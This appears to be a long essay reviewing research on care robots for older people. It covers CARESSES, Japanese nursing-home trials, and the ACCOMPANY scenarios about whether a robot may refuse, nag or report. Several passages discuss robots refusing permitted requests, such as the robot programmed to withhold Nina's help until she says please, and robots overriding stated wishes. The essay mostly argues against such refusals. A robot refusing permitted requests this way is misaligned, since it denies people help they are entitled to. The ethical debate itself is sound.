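A is 1 if the robot operates itself, T is 1 if a third party programs or drives it, and R is 1 if the participant trusts that third party. Otherwise each is 0. The model predicts a rating of 3.4 for a robot that users drive themselves, 2.5 for one they have taught, 1.5 for one that runs the manufacturer's program and 1.4 for one that a professional drives. Trust in the professional raises the last rating to 2.6. Who instructed the robot therefore affected people's sense of control more than whether it ran by itself.

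The participants then ranked the four robots for various household tasks. Yang and colleagues analysed six of these tasks:

| Task | Most preferred | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Watering plants, fetching the mail | Either self-operating robot | People most often ranked the two remotely driven robots last |
| Playing a board game with an ill mother, feeding the dog | Robot driven by the user | 43 percent preferred a robot they had taught to one driven by a professional |
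| Making a snack for a child with allergies, fetching medicine after surgery | Robot driven by the user, by a wide margin | The robot with the manufacturer's program came last |

Participants wanted more control when the risk was higher and when the helper was a robot rather than a person. However, 18 of the 21 participants were women, all were between 18 and 34, and none used the robot in the study. A healthy young adult who wants to steer a robot to her medicine may feel differently if she develops memory problems and forgets that she needs it.

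The study also assumed that each robot had one user, but Robbie has two. If Brenda and the laboratory decide most of the care plan, Robbie may seem to her like a robot she has taught and to Brian like one that other people have programmed. Brian doesn't describe it that way. For someone who forgets to wash, a prompt can restore some control if he still wants to be clean.

### Refusing a prompt that was once welcome

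Suppose that a year from now Brian waves away the washing prompt he used to appreciate. If he has the capacity to decide whether to wash, his refusal should stand. A diagnosis of dementia doesn't prove that he lacks that capacity, for which the law has its own tests. The case is harder if he can no longer understand and weigh the choice but still makes it plain that he doesn't want to wash.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that people have experiential interests, in enjoying things and avoiding distress, and critical interests, in living the kind of life they believe to be good, such as an independent or devout one. He thought that respecting autonomy means letting people shape their lives around such convictions. If they lose this ability to dementia, their earlier convictions should still be respected, even when these conflict with what they want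 now. Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed thoroughly happy. He argued that if she had earlier asked doctors not to treat any other life-threatening illness, treating her would violate her autonomy, although there might be other good reasons to do it.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She doubted that most people plan their lives around convictions of this kind, since many take life a day at a time. People who write instructions for a future with dementia also know little about what it will be like, and may be unable to revise the instructions once they find out. Dresser would give priority to the person's present interests, and judge these from what they enjoy, what distresses them and what they seem to want.

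On Dworkin's view, the robot should keep trying to get Brian washed if he had always been proud of his appearance and would have hated to be seen dirty. It might wait half an hour, use different words, play a message from Brenda and tell her if he kept refusing. On Dresser's view, the robot should consider how he is now. If he is comfortable and his skin is healthy, it should drop the prompt. If he is likely to get a painful rash, it has reason to try again, to keep him comfortable next week.

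Dworkin's approach is weakest when the evidence of a person's earlier values is poor, and a care plan is poor evidence. Brian already had dementia when he welcomed Robbie, so his approval isn't clearly the kind of earlier conviction Dworkin had in mind. Brenda could say what he used to care about, but a carer worn out by giving reminders has her own reasons for wanting the robot to keep giving them. The approach also suits large decisions better than small ones. Few people have deep convictions about exercising at three in the afternoon, so a timetable shouldn't have the same authority as a person's lifelong values. If the prompt frightens him, it seems cruel to continue it for the sake of values he used to hold.

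Dresser's approach depends on knowing what the person wants now, which is what robots are worst at detecting. A "no" may come from a misheard question, a badly timed prompt or a belief that the task is already done. Wishes also change within a day. A man might refuse a walk at two o'clock and be upset at four that nobody took him out, and Dresser's approach doesn't settle which wish should count. It also gives little weight to a proud man's dignity once he has stopped noticing that he is unwashed.

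The man who rejected the shoe reminder shows that the two views needn't conflict. He objected because he wanted to be treated as someone who could manage by himself, which was both his wish at the time and the sort of conviction Dworkin wanted to protect. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999) that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things, even when they need help to act on those values. If she is right, a carer shouldn't assume that a refusal is only a passing mood.

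A robot can't settle this dispute, but it can avoid taking a side. For a low-risk prompt, it should accept the refusal, perhaps ask once more later, and never record "no" as a failure to respond. If the refusals continue, someone who knows the person should review the plan with them and be willing to delete the prompt. How soon the robot involves a carer should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. If it wrongly accepts Brian's refusal to exercise, he misses one workout, but if he has refused every drink on a hot day, it should call Brenda that afternoon.

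## Robots in care homes: trials, daily work, and residents who say no

Robbie helps one man, whose wife is usually nearby. A robot in a care home serves many residents, and the staff who set its tasks are responsible for all of them. One resident's request may therefore conflict with a schedule made for everyone.

### How Pepper chose what to say

CARESSES, a European and Japanese project that began in 2017, tried to give a robot cultural competence, the ability to respond well to the needs of people from different cultures. The robot was Pepper, a talking humanoid 1.2 m tall that can't lift anyone or hand out medicine.

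*Knowledge Triggering, Extraction and Storage via Human-Robot Verbal Interaction* (Grassi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa, 2021) describes a store of knowledge with three layers. The most general layer lists concepts, such as tea and coffee, without tying them to a culture. A cultural layer holds sentences about each concept and an estimate of how likely someone from a given culture is to like it. A personal layer records what the robot has found out about the individual. The robot starts by guessing that an English resident would rather talk about tea and an Italian about coffee. If the English resident says she prefers coffee, the robot replaces its guess with her answer.

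The software arranges these concepts into a tree of about 3,000 topics, with more than 20,000 sentences. Each time the resident speaks, the software looks for a matching topic and jumps to it. If nothing matches, it continues along a branch that suits the person's culture and known tastes, so the robot tends to change the subject when it doesn't understand a remark.

On 18 July 2019, a widower in a British care home told the robot Pepper that he wanted to talk about his wife, and it offered to show him what it could do on its tablet. He tried again, adding that she was only 71 when she died. Pepper replied that this was very interesting and that English people were traditionally Protestant or Catholic.

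The developers traced the failure to a bug and fixed it. The next day the robot asked the man to confirm that he wanted to talk about his wife, because the project treated her as a sensitive subject, and then invited him to say more. He shared memories of her in a long conversation. The day before, Pepper had failed to recognise that he was asking for anything, which a grieving man might find harder to bear than a refusal.

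The repair worked only because the designers had already written something about wives. Grassi and colleagues later built a way for users to add a missing topic while talking to the robot, but tested it with online workers and a translator rather than residents.

### What the CARESSES trial found

Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial*, tested the robot Pepper in eight care homes in England and one in Japan, randomly assigning residents to three groups. One group had Pepper with the full software, which loaded information about English, Indian or Japanese culture before the robot and resident first met. Another had a limited version that wasn't adapted to the resident's culture and might ask an English person about sumo wrestling. The third had usual care and no robot.

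In the second week, both versions adjusted to the resident's answers, but only the full version used them to infer other preferences. If an English resident liked sumo, for example, it would infer that they might enjoy other parts of Japanese culture too.

Residents who had a robot took part in six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks, starting with a training session. They could chat, play games, watch videos, listen to music or call relatives, as much or as little as they liked. The robot, Pepper, stayed in one spot and swivelled to face them while researchers nearby monitored the sessions by video and sound.

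The researchers had hoped for 45 residents, 15 from each culture, according to *The CARESSES study protocol* (Papadopoulos, Hill and colleagues, 2020). They did not calculate how many people they needed to detect an effect, because nobody knew what size of improvement would matter. Only three of the 33 residents who completed the trial were Japanese. People with severe dementia were not eligible.

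Forty-five of the 99 residents the researchers considered eligible agreed to take part, but ten dropped out before the sessions began. Two more, both with the limited robot, left after one or two sessions. Tiredness was the most common reason for declining. In three cases the family refused consent, although the residents had passed a screening of their memory and understanding. Sorell and Draper would expect a family to justify such a veto.

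The researchers measured emotional wellbeing and loneliness with standard questionnaires before and after the two weeks:

| Group | Residents | Emotional wellbeing (0 to 100, higher is better) | Loneliness (8 to 32, higher is lonelier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version of Pepper | 12 | 83.0 → 89.3 | 14.9 → 14.3 |
| Limited version of Pepper | 11 | 74.2 → 74.9 | 18.8 → 17.2 |
| Usual care | 10 | 82.8 → 67.6 | 15.7 → 16.5 |

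Residents with the full version did significantly better on emotional wellbeing than those with usual care (p = 0.019), as did the two robot groups combined (p = 0.031). Differences in loneliness were not significant.

The wellbeing result is weaker than it looks because about 70 percent of the gap between the groups came from the usual-care group, who had no robot, getting worse. Their scores fell by 15.2 points, while the full-version group's rose by 6.3. The usual-care scores also became much more spread out, which suggests that a few residents declined sharply. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some residents may have been unhappy because they wanted a robot and saw others get one.

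Chance could also explain it. The comparison between the full version and usual care covered 12 scores, and emotional wellbeing was the only one to reach significance. If the 12 tests were independent and the robot had no effect, the probability of at least one false positive would be

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

The scores overlap, so this is only a rough guide, but one significant result out of 12 is not much evidence.

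There is even less evidence that any benefit came from the robot's cultural knowledge. After two weeks, residents rated the full version's cultural competence at 22.4 out of 28 and the limited version's at 21.3. The full version did better than the limited one at protecting residents from emotional problems that restricted their usual activities, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.066).

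The team left out medication reminders because of ethical concerns and asked staff not to rely on the robots. Pepper therefore offered entertainment that residents could ignore without consequences. The trial provides little evidence about how people respond to a robot's repeated reminders, and none about whether the robot saves staff work.

### The work of keeping robots working

The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a Japanese care home that he calls Sakura, watching staff try out three robots. Anne Allison's review of Wright's *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023) describes six-week trials of Hug, which lifts people; Paro, a robot seal; and Pepper, meant to help with recreation. Almost all the residents had some dementia or physical disability. Wright had also spent three months with engineers running the government project behind the trials. The engineers had not asked care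 workers for their views.

Hug looked like the most useful of the three. Allison reports that staff lifted residents by hand an average of 400 times a day, and Wright says more than 80 percent of the care workers reported back pain. Yet the workers rejected Hug, perhaps more firmly than they did either of the other robots. Wright told the anthropologist Danely, in *Relatives and Robots*, that they wanted to care with their own hands, and that one thought the machine moved people "like a piece of luggage".

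The robots also created work. Staff had to clean, store and update them, and move them between residents. Wright found that this took time staff would otherwise have spent talking to residents and getting to know them. He calls the engineers' view "algorithmic care" because it treats care as a series of separate physical and verbal tasks that a machine can take over one by one.

Gulf Today's *AI is coming for our aging parents ready or not* (2026) describes a more recent class led by a Pepper robot. The robot had been slumped in a corner of the facility, and after a reboot it led residents through exercises while a human handler beside it did the same movements. Residents may enjoy a class like that, but it doesn't free anyone for other work.

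Sakura didn't adopt any of the three robots because its director decided that none had saved enough labour. The staff weren't against technology in general. They already kept records on tablets, and the home later bought robot vacuum cleaners, which did a job the care workers didn't want. Allison cites a 2019 study of more than 9,000 Japanese care facilities, which found that only about 10 percent had introduced any care robot.

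Wright's account explains well why a robot can do its task and still be a burden. It is less clear whether residents shared the staff's objections. According to Allison, some residents didn't mind the robots or liked them, especially Paro, while staff objected that the machines interfered with the personal touch. The remark about luggage came from a care worker, and a woman who has to wait for help to get to the toilet might take a different view of Hug. Staff who speak for her can deny her a robot she wants, as well as impose one she dislikes.

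### More robots, more staff

Newer research reaches a more favourable conclusion about staffing. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 2017 survey of about 860 Japanese nursing homes. It compared staffing in prefectures that planned to subsidise many robots with staffing in those that planned to subsidise few or none. This comparison can show the robots' effect on staffing if the subsidy plans affected staffing only by leading more homes to get robots. Comparing homes that had robots with homes that didn't could mislead, because a well-run home may be better at both buying equipment and keeping its staff.

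Homes that adopted robots had less difficulty keeping staff. Shorenstein APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, a summary from the Stanford centre where Eggleston works, reports that they employed 28 percent more care workers and 39 percent more nurses as a result. Total employment was about 26 percent higher, but all the growth was in non-regular staff, who are often part-time.

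These effects are surprisingly large, given that the typical subsidy covered half of a robot's price, up to about $1,000. The money also came from a fund that prefectures could spend on other improvements to care, so a prefecture with an ambitious robot plan may have helped its nursing homes in other ways. Eggleston and colleagues respond that prefectures with and without subsidies were similar beforehand. But the survey did not follow the same homes from year to year, so it couldn't show a home's staffing before and after its robots arrived.

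The survey's broad definition of a robot included monitoring systems, such as sensors that alert staff when someone has slipped out of bed. Staff don't have to wheel such a sensor around, and it doesn't come between a carer and a resident's body, so it could well help in a home where Hug had failed.

There are also two possible explanations for the extra staff. Robots may have made the work easier and attracted people who wanted shorter hours, the explanation the Stanford summary favours. Or the robots may have needed more people to run them, as at Sakura. Either way, homes with robots did not operate with fewer staff.

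### Fetching residents for therapy

At Sakura, the director and staff decided whether to keep the robots. Zhong and Schmiedel asked 23 people connected with a Swiss nursing home, including five residents, how the planned robot should behave when taking residents to therapy. They divided the job into six tasks: receiving the assignment, finding the resident, reminding them of the therapy, guiding them to the therapy room, keeping in contact on the way, and handing them over.

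For each task, the interviewers first asked open questions about what mattered now and what would matter with a robot. They then laid out 14 cards, each with the name and definition of a value, such as privacy, courtesy or safety. Participants chose the three most important for the task and explained why. The researchers also held two group discussions. In the residents' discussion, three residents saw a real robot demonstrate some of the possible interactions.

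Competence, defined on its card as the ability to act to meet other people's needs, came up most often across the study. Zhong and Schmiedel explain that autonomy came up much less often than safety because it was relevant mainly when a resident refused to go, whereas safety mattered throughout the journey. The difference doesn't mean that people thought autonomy was less important.

| Group | If a resident refuses therapy | Other wishes |
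|---|---|---|
| 5 residents | Accept the decision | A say in which of the robot's services they use |
| 8 carers | Encourage, then accept | A message when the status of a task changes |
| 5 therapists | Encourage, then accept | A message about the refusal |
| 3 relatives | Encourage, then accept | Two wanted the robot to show polite authority |
| 2 bystanders | Encourage, then accept | One wanted it to learn about residents by talking to them, not from files |

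The agreement is less complete than the middle column suggests. Staff wanted to hear about a refusal so that they could intervene, so a resident who says no to the robot could have a therapist at her door five minutes later. That may be good for her, since the therapist might discover that she is ill or misheard the robot. But if the therapist has come only to repeat the robot's arguments, the resident has to refuse twice to get what everyone agreed she was entitled to.

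Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that when a resident declines therapy, the robot should explain the benefits so that she can make an informed choice, and should tell staff if she still declines. This is reasonable for a single appointment, but less so if she has heard the same explanation every week for a year.

The robot could also tell staff too much. They need to know that the resident isn't coming, but not necessarily that she finds the therapist patronising. One resident was convinced that anything he or she told the robot would remain confidential. Carers broadly agreed, but made an exception for information about a resident's physical and mental condition. The researchers recommend that the robot ask for consent before passing on health information. A few of the carers, therapists and relatives would also let it use personal details, such as progress in therapy, to persuade people, though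 one carer warned that this could be misused.

Residents' wishes could conflict with safety after therapy, when a resident might want to go back to their room alone. Carers worried about the danger to residents who can't judge the risk, and that staff might be unable to find them afterwards. The danger can justify stopping someone who doesn't understand the risk. Searching for a resident leaves staff less time for the others, but that is a weaker reason to restrict someone who does understand.

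The residents' reasons also matter. One was reluctant to tell the robot where to go, and another didn't want to burden it. The second resident might have been glad of the company if someone had explained that the robot doesn't get tired. A robot that simply obeyed would have let that resident walk back alone because of a misunderstanding.

Zhong and Schmiedel would have the robot negotiate, an approach that also came up in focus groups about robots in private homes. If the resident still wanted to go alone, the robot would accept this and notify staff. That seems right for most people, but a message may arrive too late to help a man who regularly gets lost, so staff should arrange for someone to meet him before the session ends.

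### Whose orders count

A resident may also want the robot to do something that isn't on its schedule. In *Designing for Caregiving*, Stegner and Mutlu (2022) studied seven carers in a senior living community in the American Midwest, observing some at work and interviewing five. They showed the carers pictures of robots and asked them to draw one that would help with their work. Four of the five interviewed thought the robot should follow a hierarchy of authority. One wanted a nurse manager to set its priorities and carers to be able to interrupt it. Another said residents should also be able to tell it what to do. The researchers did not interview any residents.

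Stegner and Mutlu's main example is a resident with diabetes who asks the robot for candy. The robot could defer to the carer, follow the prescribed care and refuse. It could tell the resident that it has to check, then ask the carer. Or it could use the carer's past answers to decide for itself. They favour a combination, in which the robot asks the carer about requests outside the care plan and gradually learns to ask less. They suggest that safety rules might stay fixed while the robot adapts to preferences.

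A robot that strictly follows the care plan is predictable, but the plan may not fit the situation. Someone with diabetes may want candy because her blood sugar has dropped dangerously low, and refusing it could harm her. Asking a carer is safer if the carer answers quickly. In the assisted living part of the community, however, the researchers saw a carer stop helping one resident get ready for bed so she could attend to two others. A robot that sent her another question would add to the interruptions it was supposed to reduce, and the resident would have to wait for an answer.

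Learning would let the robot ask fewer questions, but it would be learning what carers allow. If a carer approved a sweet on Monday because the resident had eaten a light lunch, the robot might wrongly treat this as general permission. If a cautious carer always said no, the robot would learn to refuse without asking, and nobody would review the decision. Stegner and Mutlu recommend a readable log so that carers can check what the robot has learned, but residents should be able to check it too.

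Learning works better for preferences, provided that the robot learns from the resident. Carers in the study knew which blankets people liked and in what order, although none of this was in the medical record. One resident gave her carer a list at bedtime that included leaving the night light on and closing the closet door. A robot should be able to follow simple requests like these without a carer's approval.

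All three methods also assume that the carer is entitled to decide about the candy. If the resident has the capacity to make that choice, a carer can advise her against it, but a robot that asks the carer's permission treats her like a child. The robot can't assess her capacity at the moment she asks. Staff could agree with her beforehand which requests the robot should simply carry out, which call for a reminder of the risk, and when it should fetch someone. Requests for cigarettes or alcohol would need the same kind of agreement.

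Stegner and Mutlu also want robots to copy the carers' habit of asking permission before a task, even when the resident can't opt out. They argue that this keeps people involved in their own care. But asking is misleading if the answer makes no difference. When a task has to happen, the robot should say so and offer whatever choice remains, such as doing it now or after breakfast. If a carer has sent it to open a window and the resident wants the window shut, the robot should normally leave it shut.

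Staff have a stronger claim to control the robot's time, because other residents need it. One of the Swiss residents thought it fair for the robot to help someone else during a therapy session instead of waiting outside. Suppose the robot arrives to take a woman to therapy and she asks to go to the garden instead. She is free to skip therapy, and the robot has no right to insist just because the session is scheduled. But whether it can take her to the garden depends on who needs it next.

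## Four fictional householders: may a robot refuse, nag or report?

A care home robot shares its time among many residents, which gives staff a reason to turn down even a harmless request. A robot that lives with one person has no other residents to serve, so refusing them a drink, nagging them or telling their family about a fall has to be justified by their own welfare, something they agreed to earlier, or the burden on their carers. ACCOMPANY, a three-year European project that began in October 2011, asked older people and carers which of these reasons they would accept.

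The name stands for Acceptable Robotics Companions for Ageing Years. The project adapted the Care-O-bot 3, a research robot from the German institute Fraunhofer, for older people who lived alone and had no significant cognitive impairment. Bedaf, Marti and de Witte describe the robot in *What are the preferred characteristics of a service robot for the elderly?* (2019). It has one jointed arm with a three-fingered gripper, a tray, and a base that moves in any direction. In the project's first scenario, the robot notices that someone watching television has drunk nothing for five hours, offers to fetch some water and brings a small bottle.

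*Using Robots to Modify Demanding or Impolite Behavior of Older People* (Draper and Sorell, 2014) describes a simple face displayed on the robot's tablet. The face looked sad when the user ignored a suggestion to drink, and annoyed when the user kept squeezing the tablet's frame, a signal meant for urgent requests.

### Six values, with autonomy first

Sorell and Draper, who worked on the project's ethics, proposed six values for the robot's designers. Autonomy comes first. The others are independence, enablement, safety (being able to avoid pain and harm), privacy (pursuing one's goals unobserved) and social connectedness (regular contact with friends and family, and safe access to strangers one chooses to meet).

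They thought a robot should refuse to drop its user off a balcony, but they did not conclude that safety should always come first, because not every threat to safety leads to a major injury. When the worst outcome is minor, or at least one the person can survive and tolerate, they thought autonomy might take priority. They conceded that a fall that is minor at 45 may be serious at 90, but a robot that intervened at every small risk would leave an older person with few choices of her own. Their test for any restriction was whether someone could also justify it to a middle-aged adult in the same position.

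Sorell and Draper also considered an objection on behalf of carers. The more help a person needs, the more her choices limit other people's, so perhaps her autonomy should count for less. They replied that the question didn't arise for ACCOMPANY, whose intended users had only moderate disabilities. This reply protects their ranking by leaving out the people who need the most care.

### Who took part in the focus groups

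The researchers tested the six values in 21 focus groups, nine in France and six each in the Netherlands and the UK. Older people, informal carers and formal carers met separately, in groups of three to eight. Bedaf, Draper and colleagues (2016), in *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey a command?*, count 122 participants: 55 older people, 30 informal carers and 37 formal carers. Draper, Sorell and colleagues, in *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*, count 123, with one more formal carer in the Netherlands.

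Each group discussed scenarios about fictional people living with a Care-O-bot. *A tentative proposal for an ethical framework* (Draper and Sorell, 2014) gives the full text of all four. Many participants had met the robot in earlier ACCOMPANY sessions, and the older people in Birmingham watched a short video of it, but all of them had to imagine living with one.

The participants were volunteers, 79 percent of them were women, and the researchers did not select older people with cognitive decline. Bedaf and colleagues still consider the participants representative of the general population, which is hard to accept. They also acknowledge that in some groups one speaker dominated the discussion. Nobody counted how many people held each opinion, so a word like "most" reflects the researchers' reading of the discussions.

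Draper and Sorell found that the groups recognised all six values and added no new ones. This is weak support for the list, because they wrote the scenarios to bring those values into conflict and also led the coding of the transcripts. They accept that the choice of scenarios almost certainly biased the results. Participants' comments on particular cases are more informative.

### Marie sends the robot for water

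Marie is 78 and has leg ulcers that will heal better if she moves around. Several times a day the robot suggests that they walk to the window together. She ignores it, because walking is uncomfortable and she is afraid of falling. She has the robot fetch water from the kitchen, although her nurse would like her to go too and let it carry the drink back. She is grateful for its reminders to take antibiotics but irritated by its reminders to raise her leg, since she hardly ever forgets and likes to get comfortable first. When the nurse asks, Marie says she is moving around more.

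Participants generally opposed the robot refusing to fetch the water. Some older people in Birmingham feared that Marie would go without and become dehydrated. Most informal carers also put her safety first, and one pointed out that she might be incapacitated. Bedaf and colleagues conclude that a robot that refused would eventually have to give in. If so, refusing would be a poor way to get Marie walking, because she could learn to wait until the robot gave in.

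All three kinds of group welcomed reminders about medicine, but they disagreed about prompts to exercise and were even more wary of a robot that tried to stop someone smoking or drinking. Draper and colleagues suggest that a reminder helps people carry out their own plans, whereas the other prompts are meant to change those plans. This distinction explains Marie's reactions well. Both of her reminders concern medical treatment, but only the one about antibiotics helps her do something she might otherwise forget. It also means that no task is always harmless to prompt. If Marie had decided to stop taking the antibiotics, the same reminder would put pressure on her. Programmers have written special algorithms for this case.

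Participants also expected the robot to learn that someone watches the eight o'clock news and to leave them alone until it was over. One informal carer didn't want it to repeat itself every five minutes like a car's seat belt alarm. But a British participant who had spent four months in a chair thought the robot could be more forthright, saying that people need a lot of persuasion to get up when they know it will hurt.

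The robot could also expose Marie's lie to the nurse. One Dutch formal carer liked the idea that patients could not cheat if the robot sent its measurements straight to the doctor. A British one suggested that the nurse and Marie look at the record together. Draper and Sorell would not let health workers use the record to check Marie's account without her consent, since patients without robots can mislead nurses too. Still, a nurse who believes the lie may look for another reason why the ulcers aren't healing. Reading the record together would give Marie a chance to explain that walking hurts, which a secret check would not.

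### Frank doesn't want new fishing friends

Frank is 89 and frail. About once a month he uses the robot's screen to talk about fishing with a childhood friend, and the conversation keeps him cheerful for days. The friend is older and in poor health. Frank's daughter worries that he will soon have nobody to talk to about fishing, and wants the robot to encourage him to join an online forum. Frank says he is too old to make new friends.

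Participants recognised that being alone is not the same as being lonely, but they generally thought it right to coax him. A Dutch participant proposed having him try the forum a couple of times, then restoring the old settings if he still disliked it. A participant in Birmingham thought the daughter could add the forum to the robot and leave him to discover it. An older person in France suggested pretending to have pressed the wrong button, and explained, "Sometimes you have to use fair means and foul to change people's minds."

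Draper and Sorell define persuasion as bringing about a willing change of attitude. They note that participants in every group accepted some subterfuge as part of persuasion, while moral philosophers usually think deliberate deception undermines autonomy. The philosophers have the better argument. If Frank's daughter openly offers to show him the forum, he learns what he would be turning down and can still say no. A staged accident might teach him the same thing, but if he found out it was staged, he would have reason to wonder what else she had changed on a machine he depends on.

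His wish also deserves more weight than Marie's refusal to walk, at least on health grounds, because nobody has prescribed the forum. The robot might mention the forum once, and would have good reason to raise it again if the friend dies.

### Nina has to say please

Nina, who is 70, had a stroke two years ago and has since become irritable. She shouts at her daughter, and two cleaners have refused to keep working for her, but she is usually polite to her friends. Somebody has programmed her robot so that when she speaks sharply, it withholds help until she says please and thank you. Nina is furious and wants the program changed.

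Many participants thought that Nina's stroke might have caused her rudeness, and that if so, people should tolerate it and the robot should do as she asked. Several felt that a woman or man of 70 shouldn't have to ask a machine nicely for a cup of tea, like a small child. Others pointed out that Nina could control herself with friends. Some disliked rudeness of any kind, even to a machine, or thought that better manners would bring her more visits and keep her cleaners from leaving. The Dutch groups were more willing than the others to let the robot encourage politeness. However, one Dutch informal carer saw no problem with her tone, because "the robot won't suffer from it", and a few people thought it could be useful for Nina to direct her anger at the robot instead of her daughter.

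Draper and Sorell noticed a flaw in the argument for tolerating Nina's rudeness. If she cannot control it, she hasn't chosen it, so respect for her autonomy is no reason to put up with it. They concluded that the robot's refusals may be acceptable if they are part of a rehabilitation plan Nina has agreed to. They compared this with physiotherapy, in which patients accept discomfort to recover.

The comparison with physiotherapy does little to justify the robot's behaviour. There, the painful movement itself does the patient good. Going without a drink can improve Nina's manners only if she can control her tone and comes to treat people better as a result, and the scenario gives no evidence of either. She also objects to the program now, so any agreement she made is in dispute. Draper and Sorell say that standing up to Nina is arguably a job for her daughter and the cleaners, whom the robot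 should not replace.

Safety is another reason to change the program. Some participants doubted that the robot could tell a rude request from an urgent one. A person who has fallen or smells burning is likely to shout without saying please.

### Louis falls, and gambles

Louis is 75, has a weak leg and falls about once a week. He can usually get up with the robot's help. He has not allowed it to alert anyone, and after one recent fall he lay on the floor for several hours and developed a bladder infection. His daughters-in-law took turns staying with him while he recovered, and found out that he was playing poker online through the robot, often at a loss. They have taken away his walking sticks so he has to use a frame, which is safer. They also want the robot to block the poker site and to alert them as soon as he falls.

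The groups usually deferred to the householder, but they made an exception for falls. The predominant view in every group was that the robot should summon help even if Louis had told it not to. Most supported a compromise that gave him some time to get up first. He could adjust the delay within narrow limits and perhaps choose who received the alert, but he couldn't switch the alert off. One Dutch carer suggested an alarm after ten minutes in the same spot. Without a delay, every fall would trigger an alert, summoning his daughters-in-law about 50 times a year, nearly always unnecessarily.

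Participants made this exception partly because the harm could be serious. They also found it incongruous for a robot to be present and do nothing while Louis lay there, since a human carer would never do that. An alert also restricts him less than most other safety measures, a point the researchers don't discuss. He can still walk, even if he might fall, and he can send away anyone who comes to help. But he loses control over who knows how frail he has become, which is a real loss if his family might use the information to press him to leave his home.

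The groups did not agree on when the robot should stop deferring to Louis, and spoke only vaguely of the point at which he would come to harm without help. The robot could find that point more easily by asking him. He banned alerts in advance, probably while sitting in his chair, and may feel differently when he is cold and unable to stand. If the robot asks whether to call someone and he doesn't answer, it should call. If he clearly says he wants another ten minutes, it has little reason to override him. If he still refuses after two hours, calling for help would override his wishes, but it would be easier to defend because the danger has grown and his judgement may be failing.

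Participants were more divided about poker. Many said the money was Louis's own, while others would have limited his stakes so that he could still pay his bills. An older person in Birmingham compared a gambling robot to a nurse coming in and suggesting a game of cards. Draper and Sorell report that participants took carers' interests seriously when they concerned the work of caring, but did not think relatives could restrict Louis to protect their inheritance. His daughters-in-law, who have already spent several days nursing him after falls, therefore have a better claim to a say about falls than about poker.

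### Three ways of settling a dispute

Participants mostly treated the scenarios as practical problems and tried first to find something both sides could accept. Older people looked for compromises, informal carers relied on persuasion, and formal carers talked about negotiating. For example, a walk could wait until Marie's programme had finished. If no compromise worked, older participants tended to think that the householder's wishes should prevail. Informal carers accepted that they might have to give way. Formal carers were the least willing to do so, and pointed out that they also had to make time for other clients.

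When they wanted to justify an answer that went against the householder, participants often gave the robot a human role. They treated it as a servant, a nurse, an extension of the nurse or a companion, and then applied the rules that a person in that role would follow. Applied consistently, the roles of servant and nurse would give opposite advice:

| Case | If the robot is a servant | If the robot is a nurse |
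|---|---|---|
| Marie wants water | Fetch it | Encourage her to come too |
| Frank rejects the forum | Drop the subject | Suggest that he try it |
| Nina gives a rude order | Obey | Perhaps work on her manners, if she has agreed to this |
| Louis wants no alerts | Keep his falls private | Call for help |
| Louis wants to play poker | Open the site | Decline to introduce him to gambling |

Participants did not apply the roles consistently. Draper and Sorell observe that people chose whichever role supported the conclusion they wanted, so the robot was Nina's servant but Louis's nurse. The roles therefore describe people's judgements without explaining them. They are still useful for telling buyers what to expect, because someone who thinks she is getting a servant will feel betrayed when the robot behaves like a nurse. Older people in the study by Bedaf, Marti and de Witte wanted the role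 to change during the day. Several wanted a butler when they had visitors, and did not want the robot to remind them to go to the toilet in front of guests.

The other approach was to assume that the householder had made an agreement before the robot arrived. A Dutch participant said, "You have chosen yourself to have that thing in your house." A French one compared ignoring the robot with consulting a doctor and then not taking the medicine. Several of the same groups had insisted that the user must always stay in control, and Bedaf and colleagues acknowledge the inconsistency.

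### Does agreeing to a robot bind someone later?

Draper and Sorell sometimes give the agreement great weight. They argue that if a person accepts a robot on the understanding that it will help her do things for herself, the robot does not undermine her autonomy by later refusing to do them for her: "The autonomously agreed contract trumps the lazy autonomous choice of the moment." But they also write that nobody should compel a person to cooperate with a robot, and that if she keeps refusing, the right response is to take the robot away and give it to someone else.

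These positions are hard to combine. If the robot won't bring Marie's water because of something she signed in the spring, it is putting pressure on her while she is thirsty, whereas if the council reclaims the robot after talking to her, she has had a choice. Only the council's approach resembles ordinary consent to treatment, which a patient can withdraw at any time. Draper and Sorell mention machines that exercise a patient's stiff limb. A physiotherapist sets up the machine, but the patient can stop using it if the pain is too great.

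Even removing the robot can be coercive when it does many jobs. Marie would lose her antibiotic reminders because she wouldn't walk to the window. Draper and colleagues compare her position with that of someone who accepts a car on condition that they give the neighbours lifts. The condition is fair if that person could manage without the car. A British participant assumed that nobody had told Marie to choose between the robot and a care home, but an informal carer thought that users should sign an agreement to have the robot instead of going into one. Under such an agreement, Marie could hardly refuse anything, because losing the robot could mean moving into a care home.

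Removing the robot after a success could also cause a problem, because users might recover more slowly on purpose to keep a helper they liked. Draper and colleagues recognise this, but think removal would be as fair as returning crutches once a leg has mended. Splitting the functions between several simpler devices would reduce both problems, since the provider could take back the exercise coach and leave the reminders.

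Draper and Sorell's practical proposals are better than their general claim about contracts. Under these proposals, the provider would explain what the robot can do, ask the person which functions would be useful, and tell her how to refuse or withdraw cooperation. She could live with the robot for a trial period, and then without it. If she repeatedly departed from the agreement, she would have an interview where she could see the evidence and discuss it. She might then decide to cooperate, or the interview might show that the agreement was flawed.

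Such an agreement can justify prompts the person finds tiresome on a particular day, because she can still ignore them. It can also justify reallocating an expensive machine she doesn't use. It is a much weaker reason for the robot to refuse a harmless request.

### Does an obedient robot make people less able?

Bedaf and colleagues use the term "care gap" for the difference between what a person can still do and what living alone requires. A robot is supposed to fill this gap. But if it does things the person can still do, she may lose the ability to do them, which would widen the gap. If the robot gives Marie her way every day, she might therefore have to leave her home sooner.

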